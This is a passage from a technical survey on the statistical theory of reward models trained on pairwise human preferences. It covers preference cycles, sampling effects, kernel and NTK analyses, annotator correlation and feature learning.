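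(1/8) × (squared error of the class in approximating the best reward gaps) + (1/24) × triangle-curl.

A larger model can shrink the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If every true and fitted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

In the three-group example, three independent draws from A, B and C are all different with probability 2/9, which makes the triangle-curl 0.96. The upper bound on the floor is 0.040 and the lower bound approaches 0.018. The actual floor is 0.038, lower than 0.057 because a third of independent pairs match an answer with itself and contribute nothing to it. The lower bound weakens quickly when some choices are lopsided, and with δ = 0.01 it is only the triangle-curl divided by 60,000. For finite data, Wills and colleagues add a term for the model's complexity and one of order 1/√n, but they do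 not work out how the model should grow with n.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss by a different principle. Let p be the pooled choice probability for a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the reward model's description of responses cannot tell apart. The excess loss then equals exactly

average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, σ(fitted gap)),

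where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two choice probabilities. The first part, the embedding loss, is the information that the description discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from any single reward. Dong and colleagues prove that a richer description never raises the embedding loss, and that cycles put a lower bound on the agreement cost.

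They conclude that a richer description can make the fit worse by exposing more cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot dialogues, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. But the decomposition does not imply that the lowest achievable loss rises. A description that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce the coarser one's reward, so its best loss is at least as low. In the three-group example, a description that does not distinguish A from C makes every p̃ one half, which gives an embedding loss of 0.038 and an agreement cost of zero. With the full description, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.038, so the total is the same. When descriptions are nested, a rising total must come from limited data, imperfect optimisation or errors in measuring the loss.

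### The fitted reward depends on which pairs people saw

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the choice of pairs affects how precisely the reward can be estimated, but not which reward is being estimated. When the model fails, the choice of pairs affects both. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit minimises the average KL divergence between true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears, and in the three-group example these weights determine the ranking.

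| Pairs compared | Fitted ranking | Excess loss on these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 0 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 0 |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 0 |
| All three equally often | three-way tie | 0.057 |
| A–B half the time, the others a quarter each | A, C, B | 0.051 |

The first three datasets have different winners, and the training loss does not reveal a problem. The ranking in the last row contradicts two of the three majorities. Typical reward-modelling data compare each response only once, so they contain no triangles, and a conflict can show up in the loss only through shared features.

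In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the fitted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it did not. The fitted reward approached the same target in both cases. Convergence to a stable reward is therefore not evidence that the reward explains the choices.

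*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* derives the target explicitly for pairs that set the best of N responses from a language model against an independent one. If no single response is very likely, the fitted reward approaches

(N − 1) log F(x) + a constant for each prompt,

where F(x) is the share of the language model's responses that x beats. For a response that beats 90 per cent and one that beats 50 per cent, the gap is 0.59 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16. If a stronger language model writes the candidates, and the same two responses now beat only 50 and 10 per cent of them, the gap at N = 2 becomes 1.61. The ranking survives, but the size of a gap reflects the collection procedure as well as the quality of the responses.

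Developers more often take the rejected response from the same N candidates. The better response then wins every comparison, and no finite reward can produce a win probability of 1. Each pair gets the same label whether the developer rejects a random candidate or the worst one, and only the pair frequencies differ. A reward model that cannot order every pair correctly will mainly fit the frequent ones. In the paper's experiments on safety data, making low-scoring responses more common among the candidates raised test accuracy, while making high-scoring ones more common lowered it substantially.

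### A kernel that can fit cycles

One reply is to give up on a reward and learn a function h(x, x′) on pairs, requiring only that h changes sign when the responses swap places. Such a function is called antisymmetric. Given a kernel k on single responses, a suitable kernel between the pairs (x₁, x₁′) and (x₂, x₂′) is

k(x₁, x₂)k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′)k(x₁′, x₂).

*A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* (2011) proves that this construction can represent any antisymmetric relation if k is flexible enough. *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data* (2012) applies it to ranking without requiring transitivity.

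Even the linear kernel on two features can produce a cycle. The only functions it allows are multiples of ab′ − ba′. With A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), ab′ − ba′ equals 0.87 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. A weight of 0.80 therefore gives all three the required log-odds of 0.69, with zero excess loss.

Allowing the two responses to interact creates a larger space to search. Antisymmetry is not the cause, since Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels*, prove that imposing it on a kernel on pairs never raises the effective dimension. They also show that the difference kernel is a special case of this construction, in which the original kernel depends only on the first response. With a constant feature added so that ordinary reward differences can still be represented, 4,096 features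 generate 8.4 million functions on pairs, compared with 4,096 for the difference kernel.

Fast eigenvalue decay makes the increase much smaller. Suppose the two responses are independent and their features have mean zero and eigenvalues 1/j². At λ = 0.0001, reward gaps account for 157 effective directions and the interactions for another 447. Each fitted direction adds about 1/(2n) to the excess logistic loss, so the interactions add about 0.022 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.0022 with 100,000. Including them is worthwhile at either size if it removes a floor of 0.057, but only above roughly 13,000 comparisons if the floor is 0.017. The larger space can also worsen the exponent of the rate, as with Lei and Shi's Gaussian kernel. One can again use held-out comparisons to choose between the two kinds of kernel.

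Although h fits the preferences better, it does not give the developer a single score to optimise. Selecting the best of 64 candidates takes 64 evaluations of a reward but up to 2,016 evaluations of h, and there may be no candidate that beats all the others. Averaging each response's win probability over a fixed set of opponents gives a single score, but the winner depends on which opponents are chosen. In the cycle, A scores highest against B, B against C, and C against A. The developer could instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Here, this policy chooses A, B and C at random with equal probability, which is a defensible compromise between the groups but does not identify a best answer.

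### Comparisons that are not independent

Labels from the same person tend to share that person's tastes, so they are worth fewer independent comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard correction from survey statistics, the Kish design effect. If labels come in clusters of g, and any two labels in a cluster have correlation c, the effective number is

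n / (1 + (g − 1)c).

With clusters of 200 annotators, one label each and a within-cluster correlation of c = 0.1, a thousand labels provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference annotators, so any value of c is an assumption.

MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* uses, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, with four labels per pair from a pool of 227 people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 judgements from 87 people. Treating each person as a cluster of average size gives the following effective sample sizes.

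| Data | Labels per person | Effective n at c = 0.01 | Effective n at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, all 41,844 labels | 184 | 14,800 | 2,160 |
| MultiPref, one label per pair | 46 | 7,200 | 1,900 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 9 | 757 | 445 |

At c = 0.1, discarding three quarters of MultiPref's labels lowers the effective number by only 12 per cent. The effective number cannot exceed about 227/c, or 2,270, however many labels the same 227 people add. Recruiting more people would help far more than asking the same people for more labels.

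A single effective n is still a simplification, because people may agree about some qualities and disagree about others. If the weight that individuals place on length has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 227 people has a standard error of at least about 0.07, however many comparisons each person makes. This limit doesn't apply to a quality that everyone values equally. Repeated labels on a pair reduce the noise in its estimated choice probability but add no new responses, so MultiPref's coverage of the feature space depends on its 10,461 pairs, not its 41,844 labels.

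Some disagreement arises because the same person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If every choice were independent and equally predictable, people would pick their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. More labels from the same people average out this noise, but not the differences between those people and everyone else.

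More labels also do not remove a bias that many annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push annotators towards particular kinds of response, such as emotionally validating ones, but they offer no direct evidence for this hypothesis from preference data. In their illustration, 20 per cent of labels come from affected annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer such a response. This shifts the pooled probability by 3 points and, for two otherwise equal responses, shifts the fitted gap by 0.12 at any n. Unlike a cycle, this shift may leave no excess loss, because a single reward can fit the biased choices perfectly.

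## When a neural reward model behaves like a kernel estimator

The rates for kernel estimators assume a fixed kernel, but most reward models are neural networks. Whether the rates apply to them depends on which weights the developer trains and how far those weights move.

### Training only the last layer

The simplest reward model is a frozen language model with a trained linear head, which outputs a weighted sum of the entries in the embedding (the vector that describes a prompt and response). Such a model is a kernel estimator with a linear kernel, so the theorems for penalised logistic regression apply without approximation.

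This kernel has finite rank because the feature vector has 4,096 entries. C_Δ therefore has at most 4,096 non-zero eigenvalues, and df(λ) cannot exceed 4,096. Each fitted direction adds about 1/(2n) to the excess logistic loss, so fitting all of them adds about 0.02 with 100,000 comparisons and 0.2 with 10,000. The second figure is large, since random guessing has a loss of only 0.69. With 10,000 comparisons, the head therefore still needs a penalty or early stopping, and its error depends on how fast the eigenvalues decay.

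If the rank is finite, the capacity condition holds for every α once the constant Q is large enough, so it imposes no formal restriction. For a linear head, α is therefore useful only for describing the decay over the range of λ that the developer might use.

### Estimating α and r

To estimate α, a developer can subtract one response's embedding from the other's in each of many pairs, compute the eigenvalues of the average outer product of these differences, and plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank. A straight stretch in the plot supports a power law, and its slope is −α. Li and colleagues use an equivalent condition, that the number of eigenvalues above λ grows like λ^(−1/α), which is easier to work with when many eigenvalues are nearly equal.

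Sampling error can make eigenvalues appear to decay when they don't. Suppose all 4,096 true eigenvalues equal 1. With 10,000 Gaussian pairs, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.13 to 2.7, a twentyfold spread. With a million pairs, they range from 0.88 to 1.13. More pairs are easy to get, because the calculation needs no labels and a language model can generate as many as the developer wants. The pairs should come from the same prompts and policies as the comparisons. Rescaling the embedding's entries also changes the kernel, and therefore both α and r.

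Estimating r requires labels. Projecting each comparison's preferred-minus-rejected difference onto the j-th eigenvector, dividing by √μⱼ and averaging over all comparisons gives a value close to half the true reward's coefficient cⱼ, if the true gaps are small. In the condition that Li and colleagues use, the sum of cⱼ² over all directions with μⱼ below λ shrinks like λ^(2r+1), so r can be found from the slope of that sum against λ on logarithmic axes, which is 2r+1. They use sums because many of a reward's coefficients may be zero, which would make a plot of single coefficients misleading.

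The noise is much harder to remove here. Each squared average is too large by about 1/n. Suppose the squared averages would be 0.1/j³ with unlimited data, and the developer has n = 100,000 comparisons. Beyond the first direction, the true values add up to 0.02, but the noise in the other 4,095 directions adds 0.04. Subtracting 1/n from each term removes the bias but not the random variation. Summing over bands of directions helps, but while the total for directions 8 to 15 is about four standard errors above zero, the total for directions 16 to 31 is less than two. The estimate of r therefore depends on a few dozen directions at most and contains almost no information about rare features, which lie in much weaker directions.

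When the reward gaps Δ are large, the averages estimate the coefficients of tanh(Δ/2), whose smoothness can differ from the reward's. Practitioners can choose λ using held-out loss, so the exponents are mainly useful for judging whether another 100,000 comparisons would help much.

### Frozen embeddings with 1,000 comparisons

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) compares training a reward head on frozen embeddings with training the whole network. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model and 1,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The head was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, so the kernel description is only approximate. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a Skywork reward model scored the choice.

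They also enlarged the training data eightfold in two ways. The first method generates new responses and has an existing reward model label them. The second, their own method LENS, generates no text. It trains an autoencoder to compress each embedding into 16 numbers, adds noise to these numbers, and decodes the result into a new embedding that keeps the original's label.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, 1,000 pairs | HH-RLHF, eightfold | TL;DR, 1,000 pairs | TL;DR, eightfold |
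|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, new text | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Low-rank adaptation, new text | 1.28 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Frozen embeddings, new text | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Frozen embeddings, LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small matrices added to the original weights. The frozen model is about as good as the fully trained one with 1,000 pairs, but the fully trained model is ahead on both datasets with eight times the text. This would be expected if the frozen description limits what the head can learn and that limit starts to matter as noise falls, though two datasets are weak evidence.

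The gains from LENS are surprising because its synthetic pairs contain no new human judgements. Under squared loss with a linear head of weights v, adding independent noise with covariance Σ to each embedding difference has the same average effect as adding the penalty vᵀΣv. LENS plausibly regularises in a similar way, by discouraging rewards that change steeply along the directions in which real embeddings vary. The shape of the noise seems to matter, because adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, giving 1.46 and 0.79 at eightfold size.

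Tao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that augmentation effectively increases the sample size. Their theorem applies only when the number of original pairs exceeds a threshold, which depends on the embedding dimension, how fast the autoencoder's error falls, and an unspecified constant. If the constant is 1, the dimension is 4,096 and the error falls as n^(−1/4), the threshold is about 17 million pairs. The theorem therefore does little to explain a gain at 1,000 pairs.

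They also varied the number of original comparisons from 100 to 50,000, and the reward of the chosen responses rose throughout. It was 0.68 with 100 pairs and, as the table shows, 1.43 with 1,000. A rate can be calculated from such a curve only if the best attainable score is known. If a perfect model would score 2.5, the shortfall fell with an exponent of 0.23 between these two points. If it would score 4, the exponent is 0.11. The curves Aouad and colleagues measured, which grow roughly logarithmically, have the same problem. Estimating an exponent for the squared error would require errors in reward gaps, or excess loss on held-out comparisons.

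### Linearising the whole network

When the developer trains every weight, the reward is no longer linear in what training changes. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Let w be the vector of all weights and w₀ its initial value. Then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right side is a linear model whose feature vector is ∇f(x; w₀), with one entry for every weight. Its kernel,

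k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀),

is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two responses are similar if the same small change in the weights raises both of their rewards. For comparisons, the feature vector is the difference between two gradients. If the initial network already gives useful rewards, training only has to learn f* − f(·; w₀), and the source condition applies to this remainder.

Training is lazy if the weights move so little that the linear model remains accurate and the kernel stays fixed. In a network with two weights, u and v, whether this happens depends on the slope the network learns. The network gives a response with a single feature x the reward f(x) = vux. The gradient is (ux, vx), so the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′. If training starts from u = 1 and v = 0, gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − v² equal to 1, so when the slope vu reaches s, the kernel has grown by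 a factor of √(1 + 4s²). That is 2 per cent growth at s = 0.1, but a factor of 4.1 at s = 2.

Multiplying the output by 100 gives f(x) = 100vux. A slope of 2 then requires only vu = 0.02, and the kernel grows by 0.08 per cent. A large output scale therefore makes training lazy. Width has a similar effect, because thousands of weights share each change in a very wide network, so none has to move far.

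Zhao shows how these premises fit together under squared loss. Let S be the output scale, e the vector of training errors, and K the NTK matrix of the unscaled network on the training data. In continuous time,

de/dt = −S²Ke.

With a fixed K, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ decays like e^(−S²μt), just as it does under the gradient-descent filter. If the eigenvalues of K stay between σ_min and σ_max, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−S²σ_min t). The speed of the weights is at most S√σ_max times the size of the errors. Adding up this speed over all time gives

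‖w − w₀‖ ≤ √σ_max ‖e₀‖ / (S σ_min),

where e₀ is the initial error. The argument looks circular, since small movement keeps the kernel stable and a stable kernel keeps the movement small. The proof closes the loop by showing that, for a large enough width and scale, the weights never reach the distance at which the kernel would change much.

The bound is useful only if σ_min is not tiny. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) reports experiments on a language model in which the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero. With σ_max = 1 and σ_min = 0.0001, the bound allows the weights to move 10,000 times as far as with σ_min = 1. Early stopping reduces the actual movement because it leaves the weakest directions mostly unfitted.

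The classical results also assume random initial weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) builds on work by Sun and Raskutti that extends the fixed-kernel result to fully connected networks with pretrained weights, again in the infinite-width limit.

Pretraining also affects the rate. For a very wide ReLU network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* gives an NTK with decay exponent α = d/(d − 1). At d = 4,096 this is 1.0002, barely above the slowest decay a kernel can have. So if the fast rates apply to reward models, real embeddings must be far from evenly spread.

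A new reward head raises a further difficulty, because the NTK changes as the head grows. The NTK is a sum of one kernel per layer. The head contributes the frozen-embedding kernel, and the contribution of the other layers is proportional to the square of the head's size, because their gradients pass through the head. If the head starts at zero, the NTK is exactly the frozen-embedding kernel at first. The other contributions then grow with the head, as v² did in the two-weight network, and their final size depends on how far the head has to grow to fit the choices.

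### Do fine-tuned language models stay lazy?

Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to language models fine-tuned with prompts and found that kernel behaviour occurs only sometimes. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore encouraged it by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. They applied LoRA to RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million weights, and compared the fine-tuned model with its linearised version. The tasks were CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which asks whether a review is positive. The table gives the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions.

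| Penalty | CoLA, KL divergence | CoLA, accuracy | SST-2, KL divergence | SST-2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.32 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty brings the two versions closer with almost no loss of accuracy, but they remain far apart. A divergence of 0.54 is about the divergence between predictions of 99 and 55 per cent, and a penalty of 10 lowers it by only a fifth. The linearised model may still classify most sentences the same way, but these figures do not support using it to predict the size of a reward gap.

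Larger models look lazier by other measures. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the NTK of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on financial sentiment analysis. The kernel's overall size changed, but the cosine similarity between its current and initial matrices stayed above 0.99. A change in size alone is harmless because it has the same effect as a change in step size. The paper proves that training then follows the initial kernel in rescaled time, plus a perturbation.

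At a cosine of 0.99, the bound still allows the perturbation to reach 14 per cent of the initial kernel's norm times the size of the loss gradient. That is small compared with the strongest direction but enormous compared with the weak ones. If the initial eigenvalues are 1/j², for example, a kernel that kept the first two directions and lost all the others would still have a cosine of 0.991 with the original. A high cosine therefore shows that the main directions are stable, but it does not rule out large changes in how the network represents a rare dangerous instruction.

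Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, report that the average weight in every parameter group of LLaMA-3-8B drifted by less than 0.011 during fine-tuning. Such small drift is not conclusive evidence that a model behaves like a kernel estimator, because 10,000 weights that each move by 0.01 in a coordinated way can shift their sum by 100. Kowsher and Chen present the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as a tool for designing training methods, not an exact description of training. Their method, which trains through only some token positions, worked well in most of their tests.

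They also measured the kernel's effective rank, defined as the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, and found values from 1.5 to 5.2. These low values do not establish that the eigenvalues decay quickly, and they cannot identify α. Eigenvalues of 1/j² give an effective rank of 1.64, and so does one eigenvalue of 1 followed by 4,095 equal ones that add up to 0.64. A large first eigenvalue often reflects a component that all inputs share, and that component cancels in comparisons. The effective rank of the difference kernel could therefore be much higher.

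The type of training also matters. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) computed the NTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 samples before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left the kernel mostly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed the model's features more. Training on comparisons is a form of supervised learning, so the supervised fine-tuning result is probably more relevant to reward models.

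None of these experiments trained a reward model on comparisons. A direct test would fit the full network and its linearised version to the same comparisons and check how often both give the highest score to the same response from a large set of candidates. It should include prompts where the best response depends on a rare feature, since the existing measures are least informative there.

### When the model can fit every choice

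The logistic loss conflicts with the assumption that the weights move only a little. If some weight vector orders every training pair correctly, no finite minimiser exists, because widening the gaps between the fitted rewards always lowers the loss.

Reward models can often fit every label in a small dataset. Even if the labels are random, a linear head with 4,096 weights can usually fit them all when there are clearly fewer than 8,192 comparisons. A full network with billions of weights can fit far more. Contradictory labels for the same pair would prevent a perfect fit, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

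The weights grow slowly. Take a single comparison whose features differ by 1, and a weight g that starts at zero. Gradient descent in continuous time gives dg/dt = 1/(1 + e^g), whose solution satisfies

g + e^g = t + 1.

The fitted gap grows like log t, without limit, from 4.6 at t = 100 to 9.2 at t = 10,000. Zhao's bound on movement fails here because it requires errors to decay exponentially. Under the logistic loss, the error 1 − σ(g) decays only like 1/t, whose sum over all time is infinite. In the two-weight network, the kernel reaches 9 times its initial size at a slope of 4.6 and 18 times at a slope of 9.2.

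Under the logistic loss, whether a network stays lazy therefore depends on how long it trains as well as on the network itself. A penalty on the distance from the initial weights restores a finite minimiser. Stopping early or using each comparison only once also limits how far the weights move. The weights must move further to express larger reward gaps, so fitting confident choices weakens the kernel approximation more than fitting close ones.

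### Interpolation in few and many dimensions

An estimator interpolates if it fits every training label exactly, including the noise. This is impossible with binary labels under the logistic loss, because an exact fit would require infinite differences in reward, so the theory concerns numerical scores under squared loss. The nearest equivalent for comparisons is predicting every training choice correctly.

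Interpolation is harmful in a fixed number of dimensions because, as n grows, training responses lie ever closer to each new response, and the fitted reward copies their noise. If the features behave like independent Gaussians and the eigenvalues decay like j^(−α), the standard variance formula gives an extra error of about (α − 1)τ² at λ = 0, where τ² is the noise variance. This error does not depend on the sample size, and at α = 2 it is about equal to the noise variance.

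The rigorous result is weaker. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of order τ²/(log n)⁴, and (log n)⁴ is about 17,600 at n = 100,000. Ignoring constants, the bound exceeds the good rate n^(−2/3) only above roughly 24 million observations. It shows that interpolation is nearly inconsistent in the limit, but it has little bearing on a preference dataset of ordinary size.

The analysis changes if the dimension d grows with n. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* assumes n is of order d^γ. With d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, γ is 1.38. For dot-product kernels on a sphere, whose eigenvalues come in blocks, 100,000 scores are enough to estimate the 4,096 linear directions but far too few for the 8.4 million quadratic ones.

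Such a kernel provides its own regularisation. Two different responses have almost no similarity in the quadratic and higher blocks, so these blocks add little to K except a constant along its diagonal. Ridge regression adds nλ to the same diagonal. The paper proves that, up to constant factors, the estimator behaves like one in a simpler model whose regularisation strength is the larger of λ and 1/n. Reducing λ below 1/n therefore makes almost no difference.

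The noise fitted at λ = 0 is of order n/d for n below d, and d/n + n/d² for n between d and d². Ignoring constants, d = 4,096 gives the following values.

| Observations | Fitted noise, as a multiple of τ² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 |
| 16.8 million | 1 |

Interpolation is worst when the sample size matches the size of a block. When the sample size falls between block sizes, the noise spreads over so many directions that little of it affects any one prediction.

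Whether 0.05 is harmless depends on the best achievable error. The paper calls an estimator persistent if reducing the regularisation from its best value to zero doesn't change the order of the error. For γ between 1 and 1.5, an estimator is persistent exactly when 2r + 1 is at most γ − 1, which here means r ≤ −0.31. The next table applies the paper's formulas to d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, again without constants.

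| Smoothness r | Best order of error | Order at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −0.2 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

Weak regularisation increases the error unless the reward is so rough that the error is large anyway. Every reward in the RKHS is above this smoothness threshold, and at r = 0 interpolation multiplies the order of the error by about 170.

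This is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds, because in high dimensions r = 0 with a fixed norm limits the linear part of the reward to a variance of order 1/4,096, which leaves almost nothing to learn. A more natural reward is a linear function of the embedding with variance 1. Ordinary regression on 4,096 features would estimate it with a squared error of about 0.04τ², and interpolation would add only a little.

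In simulations with up to 5,000 observations, the measured rates agreed with the theory. The paper also extends the ridge regression result beyond the sphere, if the eigenvalues still come in blocks and the low-degree features are not too heavy-tailed. In practice, the second condition excludes rare features. Their heavy tails also weaken the guarantee for gradient descent relative to ridge regression.

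### Training for one pass or a few

Developers often train a reward model for only one or a few passes through the comparisons. If the kernel is frozen, this is far too little training to approach interpolation in the fixed-dimensional sense. With α = 2 and n = 100,000, the harmful regime begins at λ of order n^(−2), or 10^(−10). Since λ corresponds to 1/(γT), where γ is now the step size, reaching that regime with a step size of 1 would take about 10 billion steps, or 100,000 passes at one comparison per step.

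The practical risk is milder overfitting. For a single pass with step size 1, the bounds of Wu, Bartlett and colleagues replace λ with (log n)/n, which is about 0.0001 here. If the eigenvalues are 1/j², the estimator fits about 146 directions, twice the 72 it fits at λ = n^(−2/3), the best order of λ for r = 0. Ten passes would raise the number to about 460. A smaller step size or earlier stopping corrects this, and setting either slightly wrong increases the error only modestly.

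The large-dimensional theory predicts a different result for the same training run. If 4,096 directions each have an eigenvalue of 1/4,096, one pass fits almost 90 per cent of the signal in each. The fitted noise is already close to its value at λ = 0, so further passes with a fixed kernel would change little. How much one pass overfits therefore depends on the spectrum of the embedding differences, which a developer can measure. A smooth decay favours the fixed-dimensional theory with early stopping, while a long plateau followed by a sharp drop favours the large-dimensional theory. The low effective ranks that Kowsher and Chen found do not distinguish between the two, because a kernel on the sphere also has a low effective rank until comparisons cancel its constant component.

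A fully trained network may not follow either account. As its kernel grows, each pass fits more than the initial kernel would predict, and a second or third pass may be enough to memorise choices that the first pass left uncertain. This can show up in the training loss. During the first pass, the model computes the loss on each comparison before training on it, so the running loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new data at that stage. If the training loss drops sharply at the start of the second pass while the held-out loss does not, the model is fitting individual labels faster than it is learning the preferences behind them.

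## When neural reward models learn features that a fixed kernel lacks

Every rate so far is for a kernel fixed independently of the labels, and the exponents α and r and the effective dimension are all defined relative to that kernel. When a developer trains the whole network, the labels change the features of each response, and so change the kernel. This feature learning violates the theory's starting assumption, and it matters because a reward that is rough relative to the initial kernel may be smooth relative to the trained one.

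*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trains a language model together with two linear heads, one for the mean reward and one for its spread. Its convergence theorem assumes a different setup, in which the language model's output is a fixed input and smooth functions of it are fitted with building blocks such as splines. The theorem therefore covers learning a reward from given features, but not learning the features themselves.

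### A reward with one hidden direction

A single-index reward applies a curve g to one direction of the description:

f*(x) = g(θ · x),

where θ is a vector of length 1. Suppose that θ measures formality and people dislike responses that are too formal or too casual. The curve then peaks in the middle. Someone who knew θ would only have to fit a function of one variable, but a kernel estimator doesn't know θ and cannot learn it by changing its kernel.

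The disadvantage of a fixed kernel is easiest to calculate when the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning its value stays the same if both inputs rotate together. Linear and Gaussian kernels have this property, as does the neural tangent kernel of a very wide, fully connected network with random Gaussian initial weights. Suppose we ignore prompts and the responses are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Suppose also that the reward is a polynomial of degree q in θ · x, with variance 1 and uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. Across all choices of θ, such polynomials span a space of N_q dimensions, where N_q is about d^q/q! for large d.

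A kernel estimator fitted to n comparisons is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ) − k(·, xᵢ′). These functions depend on the responses in the data but not on θ. Averaged over all possible θ, the reward's variance spreads equally over the N_q directions, so n functions capture at most a fraction n/N_q of it. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same expected error for every θ, which means that for each single θ

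expected squared error ≥ 1 − n/N_q.

The bound holds even if the labels contain no noise. It implies that the kernel needs on the order of d^q observations, or about 17 million for q = 2 and d = 4,096. The exact number of quadratic directions is 8.4 million, so a reward fitted to 100,000 comparisons can explain at most 1.2 per cent of the variance of a quadratic single-index reward. Explaining half the variance takes at least 4.2 million comparisons. For q = 3 there are 11.5 billion directions. Linear rewards have only 4,096, so feature learning adds little if people's preferences are roughly linear in the embedding.

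### Real embeddings use fewer directions

The figure of 17 million applies when responses vary equally in all 4,096 directions. If they varied equally in only 50, there would be 1,274 quadratic directions, and 100,000 comparisons would be plenty. A smooth decay in the embedding eigenvalues has a similar effect. If they fall as 1/j², the quadratic features have eigenvalues of about 1/(i²j²), and only 246 of these exceed 0.0001.

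A fixed kernel can learn a reward that is nonlinear along a direction in which responses vary a lot. If responses vary little in that direction, the kernel shrinks the effect almost to zero. Feature learning may not fix this, because a network's gradient along a direction is also small when inputs hardly vary there. Both methods therefore have difficulty learning how a rare feature, such as a dangerous instruction, affects the reward.

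The practical advantage of feature learning therefore depends on the spectrum of real embeddings and on where the reward lies within it. The earlier comparison of frozen and fully trained reward models doesn't resolve this, because any useful information missing from the frozen features need not be a hidden direction of this kind.

### How a network finds the direction

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer can find θ. In its model, the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all d directions, the curve g is a polynomial that is bounded above, and each label is a numerical score with bounded noise. Each of the network's N neurons computes a fixed nonlinear function of w · x, where w is a unit vector, and the network outputs a weighted average of the neurons' values.

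Training has two stages. The first holds the output weights fixed and updates the directions w using a stream of new responses, each used once. A response with score y changes w in proportion to y·e^(y/β), so high-scoring responses have more influence, to a degree set by the temperature β. The second stage holds the directions fixed and fits the output weights to new data by weighted ridge regression. This makes the second stage an ordinary kernel method, with a kernel that the first stage learned from labels.

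Learning θ is hardest at the start, because in 4,096 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and θ is typically about 1/64. How fast the cosine grows depends on the information exponent q, the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, at which the labels correlate with a Hermite polynomial in u = θ · x. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when u is Gaussian. The second is u² − 1 and the fourth is u⁴ − 6u² + 3. The average push towards θ is proportional to the cosine raised to the power q − 1. At a cosine of 1/64, the push is therefore 4,096 times weaker for q = 4 than for q = 2, apart from constants.

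Weighting by e^(y/β) can lower this exponent. Take the reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), which peaks at u = ±1.73. Its raw scores have no correlation with u² − 1. But

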